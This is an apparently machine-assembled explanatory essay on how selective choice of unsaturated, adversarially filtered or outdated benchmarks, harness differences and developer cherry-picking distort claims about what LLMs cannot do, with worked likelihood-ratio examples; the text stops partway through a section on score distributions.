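# How selective choice of unsaturated benchmarks distorts judgments about AI capability limits

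## What does it take to show that a model cannot do something?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, follow progress, and argue about what large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) cannot do. The argument usually starts from a test on which the best models do badly. If the test is of planning, for example, the conclusion is that the models cannot plan. This is a limit claim, a statement that a model or a type of model lacks some capacity.

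Arguments that a model cannot do something seldom use a fair sample of benchmarks. Developers stop reporting benchmarks their models have solved, researchers build new ones that current models fail, and failures attract attention. How much this selection matters depends on what a failed test can show even when nobody has gone looking for failures.

### How a score comes about

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes a benchmark as a dataset plus a performance metric. It also distinguishes a question from the prompt, the text that reaches the model. A tester asking for the sum of 23 and 34, for example, has to choose among many wordings. The score can depend on that choice, on the text the model then produces, and on how a grader checks it, either against an answer key or, for programming tasks, by running the code.

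Tasks with many steps, such as repairing a bug in a large program, also require a harness (some papers call it the scaffold), the software around the model during a test that determines what the model sees, remembers and may use. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the choice of harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. One of its examples comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where GPT-5 solved 46% of a small set of software bugs in one harness and 12% in another.

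Gaps of that size are probably not typical. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that most published comparisons ran each combination of model and harness only once, even though scores vary between identical runs. They tested seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, with reruns as a control. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. On a larger set, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve harness comparisons.

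This evidence is better controlled, but the exceptions should worry anyone claiming that a model cannot do something. One model trailed by 8 to 9 points in a harness that did not continue its answers when they hit a length cap. Liu and Han also cite a study in which a single harness scored 19.1% or 73.4% depending on how completely the testers had connected it to the benchmark. The harness's effect also varies with the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, and reports values from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark (with a very wide margin of error) to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard.

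A model can fail a test because of formatting alone. In *Augur* (2026), one fine-tuned model went from 0% to 73% when the testers changed only the wording around each case. Under the generic wording, the models gave answers outside the five permitted options, so the grader marked them wrong. The percentages are rough because there were only 11 cases, but the cause is clear enough. Elicitation is the general term for the prompting, tools, reasoning budget and harness that testers use to draw out a model's best performance.

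Scores also have a floor and a ceiling. On a four-option multiple-choice test, blind guessing earns about 25%, so a model that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 40%, double the share it knows. If 6% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 94%. OpenAI reported a similar problem with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark of real software bugs, where many of the tasks models most often failed had tests that reject working solutions.

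### Two meanings of "unsaturated"

That last example comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which also gives the most careful definition of saturation. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that level, it calls the benchmark stagnated.

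To measure this they take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divide it by the standard error of that gap, which gives a ratio R. The saturation index is exp(−R²). It approaches 1 when the top models bunch together and 0 when they spread out. Three of their cases, from the leaderboards they used:

| Benchmark | Gap, first to fifth | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Math-500 (mathematics problems) | 1.0 points | 0.92 |
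| LiveBench (regularly refreshed questions) | 1.1 points | 0.99 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 11.4 points | 0.22 |

The top models on Math-500 scored 98% or more, which left almost no room for improvement, while the top models on LiveBench scored only about 79%. The index is still higher for LiveBench because it measures how closely the top scores bunch together and uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. It also has a low threshold for bunching, because Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32 to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. The same adjustment gives LiveBench a standard error of 10 points, compared with about 2 under the textbook formula.

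"Unsaturated" can mean that a benchmark still separates the best models, or that the best models still score well below the ceiling. LiveBench was unsaturated only in the second sense. Claims about capability limits depend on the second sense, because they require a test that models have not yet mastered, whether or not it separates the best ones.

A holdout task is one that models still fail although they have solved most other tasks said to need the same capacity. This differs from held-out test data, which are questions that developers keep out of training. A holdout task may show a real limit of that capacity, or it may just be an odd test.

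### Three strengths of limit claim

The weakest limit claim is that one model failed under one set-up, for example that GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting and in the HAL Generalist harness, solved 12% of SWE-bench Verified Mini. Supporting such a claim requires a full record of the run and some repeats, because scores can vary between runs. Liu and Han cite ten runs of an unchanged set-up that differed by up to 6 points. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, recommends publishing at least the model version, the harness, the tool permissions, the rules for retries and timeouts, and the environment. The claim does not support conclusions about other set-ups, since GPT-5 scored 46% in a different harness.

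The claim "No current model can keep the plot of a 500-page novel consistent, however people prompt it" is about today's models at their best, so supporting it depends mostly on elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's abilities. Developers who want to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous need the same kind of support, and safety researchers have spelled out what it requires. In *Safety Cases* (2024), an "inability argument" starts from proxy tasks, chosen so that a model which fails them could not do the dangerous thing either. The model must fail these tasks even after its developers have fine-tuned it (trained it further) on them. The developers also need grounds for believing that fine-tuning reliably brings such abilities out. That last requirement is easy to skip, but if fine-tuning would have missed the ability, the model's failure is not evidence that the ability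 is absent. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which works through the case of cyberattacks, treats state-of-the-art elicitation as the most demanding standard. Even a claim that meets this standard can become outdated, because both models and elicitation improve.

"A system trained only to predict text cannot come to understand language" is a claim about what is possible in principle. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) attributes an argument of this kind to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who reasoned from the training objective and not from test scores. That is the right type of evidence for such a claim, which needs a proof, or at least an argument from how the system works, with assumptions that fit the systems people actually use.

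A proof that a model cannot do something may not apply to the way the model is used. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss a theoretical result that transformers, the standard LLM design, cannot solve many step-by-step problems if they must answer in a single pass through the network. Each intermediate step the model writes down extends what it can compute. The theorem is still true, but we can infer rather little from it about a model that writes out its reasoning first. Benchmark failures, however many, cannot by themselves show that a kind of system is incapable of something in principle, because another system of the same kind might succeed.

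### Why success and failure weigh differently

Harding and Sharadin hold that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions (prompt, sampling method, tools), it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They mean only that an attempt at the task is the best explanation of the output, so a refusal would not count as a failed attempt.

A model can do a task if at least one set-up lets it succeed, so finding one is enough to show that it can. Showing that it cannot would require showing that every set-up fails, and nobody can run them all.

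A model can complete a task without having the capability that the task is meant to test, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes too far in holding that completion "conclusively establishes" the capability. A program that prints random text will occasionally print a correct answer. A chatbot told "Whatever I ask, output 57" will get 23 + 34 right. More seriously, Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a public dataset that researchers were using to test causal reasoning.

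One proposed check is whether a model's answer changes when a relevant detail of the problem changes, such as 23 becoming 24, but stays the same when "plus" replaces "+". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly defines a capability as requiring performance that is significantly above a baseline and survives small rewordings. A success that passes such checks on a problem absent from the training data is strong evidence of a capacity, while a single correct answer may be luck.

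A model can fail a task for many reasons other than lacking the ability. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf adapt the distinction to machines, defining performance as how closely behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material but panics in the exam has competence but performs poorly. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model's failure always means it lacks competence.

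Researchers had found that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

Other failures come from how a model receives text. LLMs read text in chunks called tokens, so "strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that miscounting the word's letters is therefore not strong evidence of how well a model thinks. The required answer format can also hide an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that cannot answer in the form a false-belief test requires, but may show the relevant competence in the probabilities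 they assign to the possible answers. A failure can also come from an ambiguous question or an error in reading the model's answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

Anyone who wants to believe that a model has an ability can always blame its failures on the harness, the prompt or the tokens. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, warn that such explanations need independent support, and that researchers rarely supply it even for humans. *Deflating Deflationism* likewise calls for an explanation of the failure that is more plausible than the absence of the capacity.

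In tests by Taylor Webb and colleagues, LLMs matched or beat average human performance on analogies between strings of letters. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models' performance fell. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which LLMs do poorly without a tool for running code. This explanation deserves consideration because testers can check it by giving the models such a tool and seeing whether performance recovers. A failure that persists after testers have tried the plausible remedies is real evidence, though not proof, that a model lacks the capacity.

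### The inference and its missing premise

Most arguments from a failed benchmark have this form:

1. Benchmark B tests capacity K.
2. The best models fail B.
3. Therefore, the best models lack K.

The word "tests" in the first premise can mean that passing B requires K, or that K is enough to pass B. A pass is evidence of K only if the first is true. Saxon and colleagues observe that a diligent scholar and a printed answer key would both score 100% on an exam. A claim that a model lacks K needs the second. Passing a planning puzzle that also demands perfect counting over 200 moves may be excellent proof that a model can plan, but failing it is poor proof that the model cannot, since a model that plans well but miscounts will also fail.

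The second premise needs a standard for "fail," which might mean scoring below the average person, below half marks, or no better than guessing. A model that solves 40% of a set of hard open-ended problems has perhaps failed by the first two standards, but "unreliable" describes it better than "incapable." The conclusion can also be no stronger than the premises, so if the second premise rests on one harness and one prompt, the conclusion cannot be about what LLMs can do in principle.

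The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that nobody picked B because models fail it. Suppose twenty benchmarks can reasonably be said to test K, and models have solved eighteen of them. These twenty are the benchmark pool, all the benchmarks an author could have cited for or against the claim. An author who cites only the two unsolved benchmarks can defend both stated premises, and the reader never learns about the other eighteen. The conclusion then depends largely on the author's selection rule, the stated or unstated way of picking benchmarks from the pool.

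How a failed benchmark was chosen matters because a model can have a capability and still fail a test of it. If having the capability guaranteed a pass, a single failure would show that the model lacked it, however the failure was found. But some benchmarks have bad answer keys, awkward formats or extra demands that have little to do with the capability, and models can keep failing these after they have acquired it. Someone who searches the available benchmarks for failures is therefore especially likely to pick a defective one.

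## How do benchmarks come to be ones that models fail?

Anyone looking for a benchmark that models fail chooses from a set that other people have already filtered. Papers also keep citing failures by models that are years out of date. The evidence for these effects varies in quality. Companies select in the opposite direction, announcing the scores that make their models look good.

### Solved tests drop out of view

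To count how many benchmarks were saturated by their definition, Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba released about their models between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They kept the text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added widely cited benchmarks and some that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests, which brought the total to 60.

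Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, the paper's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The top models can have similar scores that are well below full marks, as they did on LiveBench, so these figures do not mean that models had solved 29 of the tests. The sample probably also misses benchmarks that nobody runs any more, because they soon lack a current leaderboard.

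Benchmark builders have few reliable ways to delay saturation. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, too few to detect any but a very large effect. Tests with open-ended answers stayed unsaturated no longer than multiple-choice ones, in a comparison of similarly sized groups (31 and 28). Larger tests had lower saturation index values, partly because more questions reduce the standard error, which makes the same gap between models larger relative to that error.

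Tests that experts had written or curated were less saturated than others of similar age, though the comparison is shaky because the kinds of test differed so much in average age. Two of the expert tests that were slow to saturate are ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language tasks. Both were built around tasks that machines found hard, so neither is a neutral sample of what experts care about. The stated aim of the ARC series is to measure a "residual gap" between people and AI, and BIG-Bench Hard was assembled from tasks on which earlier models had done worse than the average person.

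A saturated test disappears from view only when people stop reporting it. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models during 2025. About 72% of those benchmarks had come out in the previous three years. The researchers also ranked the benchmarks by popularity within different groups of models:

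| Benchmark | Rank among closed models | Rank among open-weight models | Rank among fully open-source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35 | 6 | 1 |
| MATH | 24 | 11 | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 4 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6 | 10 | – |

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that companies offer them only through their own services. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam on which leading models score above 90%. Developers of the ten fully open-source models reported it more often than any other benchmark, but developers of closed models had largely stopped reporting it. Someone who read only the closed models' announcements would have seen Humanity's Last Exam far more often than MMLU.

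GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, may be the next benchmark to be retired. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats it as typical of a style of test that is no longer useful.

### New tests start from what models get wrong

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually explicit filter for choosing its benchmark's questions. The organisers tested each proposed question on the leading models of the time and rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Expert reviewers then assessed these questions, and the finished exam contains 2,500.

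The models then scored poorly on the benchmark, which Phan and colleagues present as evidence of "a significant gap" between current models and human experts. Such a gap may well have existed, but low scores at launch were close to guaranteed because the organisers had removed the questions that models could answer. More than four in five attempts to stump the models had failed, and the score leaves out the correct answers the models gave in those attempts.

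*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) explains why scores on adversarially collected test sets should not be read as levels of ability. People build these sets by writing questions while interacting with a model and keeping the ones it gets wrong. If a model answers 99% of 100,000 questions correctly, it will score zero on a new test made up of the 1,000 it missed. Anyone can build such a test for any model that makes mistakes, so the zero doesn't show whether the model is good or bad. Models that closely resemble it will also do badly, however able they are.

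Bowman's argument applies to people as well. In many language tasks, careful annotators disagree about the right answer, and the answer key records the majority view. A competent person will therefore sometimes differ from the key, and would also score 0% on a test set made up only of those cases. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on test sets selected this way are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". He says that whether the sets are useful for comparing models is largely a separate question.

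Filtering with a different model is less drastic but has a similar problem. Bowman discusses AFLite, a method that uses a group of weak models to decide which questions to remove. The model that researchers then test no longer has to score zero, but its score can still be arbitrarily far from its score on the unfiltered questions.

Papers that cite results from adversarial tests often don't mention how the questions were collected. Bowman looked at work citing one such test, which measures whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. One paper used the scores to claim that language models ignore negation, and another used them to say that numerical reasoning is difficult for the models. Neither mentioned that the questions had been collected by looking for ones that models got wrong.

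The filter also increases the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. If contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong official answer, and the model knows the right answer to 80% of all the questions, the organisers will discard the 760 of the 950 sound questions that it gets right. That leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct response to a faulty question doesn't match the official answer. Faulty questions rise from 5% of the total to about 21%. If the model knew 95% of the answers, they would make up about half.

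Expert review is meant to catch such questions, but it misses some. Baack and colleagues cite a July 2025 review of Humanity's Last Exam by the research organisation FutureHouse. It found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Some of those answers may still be correct, but the share is large enough that when a model misses a question in those subjects, it is hard to tell whether the model or the official answer is wrong. Developers kept citing the exam, and more than 60% of its mentions in their 2025 announcements came after the review.

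Filtering out questions that models answer correctly ensures that a benchmark is hard only for the models the organisers used, and perhaps for closely related ones. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page that collects published results, shows the best score rising from 9.1% to 54.0% in the 15 months to April 2026. Those numbers are rough, since the same page elsewhere lists the top model at under 35%. If they are roughly right, much of what looked like a limit of AI in early 2025 applied only to the models then available.

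As models improve, people who want an unsaturated benchmark have to look further for tasks that models fail. Epoch AI describes the challenge as "finding places where models still struggle". Old reasoning tests used written questions that were easy to grade, took an expert a few hours at most, and suited human experts better than models. Epoch AI suggests that benchmark builders relax one or more of these four conditions.

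For one of its examples, the staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and asked models at which step of the instructions each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.

Each change from the old format adds new ways to fail, some of which have little to do with reasoning. A model may understand the assembly but mistake one screw for another in the photograph. In a software project that lasts for weeks, an early mistake can ruin all the later work. Giving up "expert human superiority" can mean using unsolved mathematical problems. A model that fails to solve one has done no worse than all the mathematicians who tried before it, so its failure can't support the claim that models lack something people have.

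### Do low scores attract attention?

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI writes in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that he suspects benchmarks on which the top models do badly tend to capture attention. He says this in one sentence, while discussing why it is hard to test whether models' skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and offers no data for it.

In a headline, Neuroscience News called *Humanity's Last Exam* "The Super-Benchmark AI Is Currently Failing", and it told readers that "humans excel" at the exam. That can only be true of specialists in their own fields, since the questions range from ancient Palmyrene inscriptions to the microanatomy of birds. The article's "top AI models" are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024.

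Small, absurd mistakes are also memorable. According to Epoch AI, some models advise walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned, and GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets one school mathematics question wrong. People get that question wrong too, and Epoch AI has the impression that such mistakes are becoming harder to find. To know whether memorable failures draw attention away from successes, someone would have to count both.

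The closest thing to a count weakly suggests the opposite. Akhtar and colleagues found that heavily cited benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the association was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for age (correlation 0.22, p = 0.12). If researchers favored tests that models fail, the correlation should be negative. However, this is poor evidence against Burnham, because citations accumulate over years and reflect what researchers read rather than what newspapers print. A test with mediocre top scores can also have a high saturation index.

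A better study would take every benchmark released in a given period and compare its press coverage with the best model's score at launch. Burnham's idea is plausible, but without such a study there isn't enough evidence to estimate the size of the effect or to dismiss a particular result because of it.

### Old failures quoted as present limits

For the citation of outdated failures there is much more to go on. Bowman traced one influential case. SQuAD is a reading test in which a model answers questions about a short passage. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple program could add text to the passages that fooled many of the best systems but not people. Bowman set the best system they had tested beside two later ones. The scores are F1, which measures how far an answer overlaps with the reference answer, and AddSent and AddOneSent are the two altered versions of the test:

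| Version of the test | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 |

On AddSent, the gap to a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years. The weakness had shrunk but remained, as the extra text lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, compared with 42 for ReasoNet. Even so, an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems", and Bowman found similar claims in other well-cited work.

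Analyses of a model inevitably lag behind its release, because it takes time to analyse a model properly. Bowman drew a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 language-processing conference. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which dates from 2018. The median lag was nearly three years. A lag that long matters because newer models can be much better. On one small test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the later model DeBERTa reached 96%. A literature review written then would have combined the successes of the newest models with the weaknesses of much older ones, as though both belonged to the same technology.

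Bowman sees much of this as an overreaction to hype. A more mundane motive probably accounts for a good deal of it as well: researchers proposing a new method need a problem for it to solve. One of Bowman's examples is a paper that motivates a new training technique by citing Bender and Koller's argument that meaning can't be learned from text alone, even though the technique still trains the model only on text.

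His samples were tiny. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined the same problem across thousands of papers. They searched a large database of academic work for papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026, then used a language model to screen 112,303 candidates. This left 18,574 papers that had tested named LLMs on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding.

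For each paper, they compared the strongest model it tested with the strongest model publicly available at the time of testing. They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single number and sets GPT-5 at 150. The scale also depends on how those benchmarks were designed. In the median paper, the strongest tested model trailed the best available one by 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

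The size of that gap depends heavily on assumptions about when the tests took place. Fewer than one in five of the papers with readable full text gave a test date, and for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowers the overall gap to 3.83 points, while assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

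Perhaps authors who record their dates also choose which models to test more carefully. Or perhaps most authors finish testing long before they publish, in which case they chose reasonably good models and the journals were slow. Slow journals are as much of a problem as poor model choices for a reader who wants to know what AI can do today.

Many abstracts make the problem worse by stating conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% do this (plus or minus about five points), and the share has grown each year. Papers also give few details of elicitation. Among those with readable full text that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on.

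However, nobody reran the experiments. The paper cautions that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth," and a newer model might fail the same tests. The audit does establish that many papers make claims about a wider class of models than they tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered the hypothesis that authors who want to report failure pick weak models to test, but the data did not confirm it. Across 12,660 papers, after adjustment for field, year and journal, the gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions than in those with positive ones (95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger). The gap therefore affects optimistic and pessimistic papers about equally.

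Research that lags equally in reporting models' successes and failures can still distort judgments about limits. A 2023 model's success on a sound test of some skill remains evidence in 2026 that models can have that skill, but a failure becomes weaker evidence of what models can do as newer ones appear. Such research will therefore understate what current models can do, even if the researchers are unbiased.

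### Developers select in the other direction

Companies have the opposite incentive, and their choices are easier to observe because they are published. In the announcements that Baack and colleagues collected, 63.2% of the 231 benchmarks were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. Even the most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Companies also categorized the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one, while others listed it under reasoning or agent skills. The researchers conclude that companies use benchmarks more to tell a story about progress than as standard measurements.

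That reading is plausible, but the numbers do not prove it. The 139 models included image, audio and video generators, which need different tests from chatbots. The announcements also include only the scores a company chose to publish, so nobody can tell from them how many bad scores it left out.

Missing scores have the same ambiguity. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no reported result on GPQA Diamond, and that outsiders cannot know whether the developers skipped the test or withheld the result.

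A developer can also keep the same test and choose among versions of the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

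To see what this is worth, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so the difference is just noise, but a company that may keep the higher score gets to keep the noise as well. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.)

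*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

None of this has to be intentional. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Most had published scores above the median score the researchers got across a range of plausible prompts. A developer who reports the score from whichever prompt worked best during development will produce this pattern. Someone who stops after seeing the model fail on a few prompts can end up reporting a score below the median.

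Epoch AI ran GPQA itself on models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that most developers' published scores closely matched its own. This suggests that outright inflation is less common than these cases imply. However, the check only covers whether published scores are accurate, not which scores a company decides to publish.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' overall ability twice, once from nine benchmarks on which leading labs had reported scores and once from ten on which they had not. If labs trained for the benchmarks they reported, or reported only those that flattered their models, their models should look stronger on the first set. The study found no statistically significant evidence of this. With so few benchmarks, it could have missed a modest effect, and it counted a benchmark as reported for every lab if even one lab had reported a score on it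 once.

The two kinds of selection do not cancel out. A company's announcement and a sceptic's essay cite different benchmarks, and a reader who averages their conclusions still does not know how models perform on the benchmarks that neither cites.

### What hard tests are good for

People who build hard benchmarks have a good answer to most of these complaints. If every leading model gets a question right, it adds the same point to every score and cannot show which model is better, or whether next year's will be better. Only questions that some models miss still provide this information. Phan and colleagues give this as their reason for writing a harder exam, and Akhtar and colleagues advise builders to use larger tests, harder examples and regular updates.

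Selecting questions for difficulty does little harm to tracking progress, as long as every model takes the same test. A rise from 9% to 54% on Humanity's Last Exam would be a real change, provided the questions had not leaked into training data, even though the 9% meant little by itself. Retiring a solved test is also reasonable, because there is no point in paying to run a test that every model passes.

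The mistake is to infer from a low score that a model lacks an ability. Baack and colleagues point out that the exam's creators warn against the opposite mistake, saying that a high score "would not alone suggest" that a model can do research on its own or has reached general intelligence. A low score calls for just as much caution, because before calculating the scores, the creators removed the questions that models could answer.

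## How much does a failed benchmark prove if it was picked because models fail it?

Suppose a model that has some capacity still fails any given benchmark 5% of the time for irrelevant reasons, such as a wrong answer key or a badly connected harness. A model that lacks the capacity fails 90% of the time and passes the rest by luck. These numbers are invented to illustrate how picking benchmarks because models fail them affects the evidence.

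The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of the result if the model lacks the capacity, divided by its probability if the model has it. For a failure on a benchmark named in advance, the ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a reader who began at 50:50 should now be about 95% sure that the model lacks the capacity.

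Suppose a critic looks through 40 benchmarks and reports one that the model failed. A model without the capacity would almost certainly fail at least one of them. But a capable model with an independent 95% chance of passing each benchmark would also fail at least one 87% of the time, since its chance of passing all 40 is 0.95^40, or about 0.13. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.15, so a reader who was 50% confident that the model lacks the capacity should become only 53% confident.

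| Benchmarks searched | Chance that a capable model fails at least one | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (named in advance) | 5% | 18 | 95% |
| 2 | 10% | 10 | 91% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 82% |
| 8 | 34% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 40 | 87% | 1.15 | 53% |

Reporting a specific failure is no stronger evidence than reporting "some failure". If the critic picks at random among the failures, each benchmark has a fortieth of the total chance of being reported, whether or not the model has the capacity, so the factor cancels. Citing several failures helps much less if the critic found them by searching than if the benchmarks were named in advance. Three failures named in advance would have a ratio of 18 × 18 × 18, or 5,832. A capable model fails three or more of 40 benchmarks about 32% of the time, so three failures found by searching have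 a ratio of about 3.

The calculation assumes that irrelevant failures are independent, but real benchmarks share harnesses, answer formats and even questions. A capable model that fails one benchmark because of its answer format will probably fail others that use the same format, so 40 related benchmarks give it fewer separate chances to fail by accident than 40 independent ones would. If the 40 are equivalent to only 8 independent benchmarks, the ratio is about 3.

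Geneticists face the same problem when they test many related variants, and *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* lists several formulas for the effective number of tests. For 40 tests with pairwise correlations of 0.9, one formula gives about 8 effective tests and another gives 5; at a correlation of 0.5, they give 30 and 21. So a critic needs very strong correlations to recover much of the lost evidence, and even then the ratio stays far below 18.

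### Why the method of finding a failure matters

It may seem odd that the same fact can be worth 18 or 1.15. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, explain it with a puzzle about three prisoners, two of whom will be executed. One prisoner asks the jailer to name another who will die, and the jailer names one. If the jailer chooses at random when both others will die, the first prisoner's risk stays at 2/3 rather than falling to 1/2. At least one of the other two was always going to die, so the jailer could have named someone in any case.

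Grünwald and Halpern show that when someone reports a fact, updating on that fact alone gives the right probabilities only if the speaker was equally likely to report it in every situation where it is true, and that this condition seldom holds. A critic with 40 benchmarks to choose from is in much the same position as the jailer in the three-prisoners puzzle, who can always name another prisoner who will be executed. The critic can nearly always name a benchmark that models fail.

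Some statisticians dispute this, arguing that data mean the same thing whatever the motives of the person who collected them. The argument came up when Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, questioned a run in which Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 out of 46 online. Nakamura replied that Kramnik had picked those 46 games out of more than 3,500. Three statisticians objected that this reply violates the likelihood principle, under which the rule for when to stop collecting data is irrelevant. *A Chess Scandal Revisited* answers that the principle allows an analyst to ignore results that never occurred, but not games that Nakamura actually played.

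Simonsohn (2014) argues in *Posterior-Hacking* that replacing significance tests with Bayesian methods doesn't solve the problem of selective reporting. He and two colleagues had earlier chosen among analyses to produce the false result that listening to a song about being 64 made students 1.4 years younger. A Bayesian analysis of only the reported results misleads in the same way, because it also leaves out the unreported ones.

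### What the full count would show

Suppose the critic publishes all 40 results, with 3 failures and 37 passes. Each failure still multiplies the odds that the model lacks the capacity by 18, but each pass multiplies the odds that it has the capacity by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. Together, the results multiply the odds that the model has the capacity by more than 10^32.

A number that large isn't credible, because it assumes that the benchmarks are fully independent and that there are only two kinds of model. But even if the evidence is equivalent to only eight independent benchmarks, with one failure and seven passes, it favours the model having the capacity by about 390,000 to 1. With 40 independent benchmarks, the model would have to fail at least 18 for the results to favour it lacking the capacity.

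If the full list isn't available, someone other than the critic can draw a benchmark at random from a pool fixed beforehand. *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* proposes this for journal editors, because authors can run endless checks and report only the favourable ones. A check drawn by the editor keeps its full value as evidence, while the value of the author's own checks approaches zero as the number of unreported ones grows. Formal corrections for multiple comparisons also try to address this kind of search.

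### The lowest of twenty scores

Most capacities come in degrees, so we can repeat the exercise with scores. Suppose a model averages 70 on 20 equally hard tests of one skill. Its scores vary because the tests differ in their details and each run involves some luck. They follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points.

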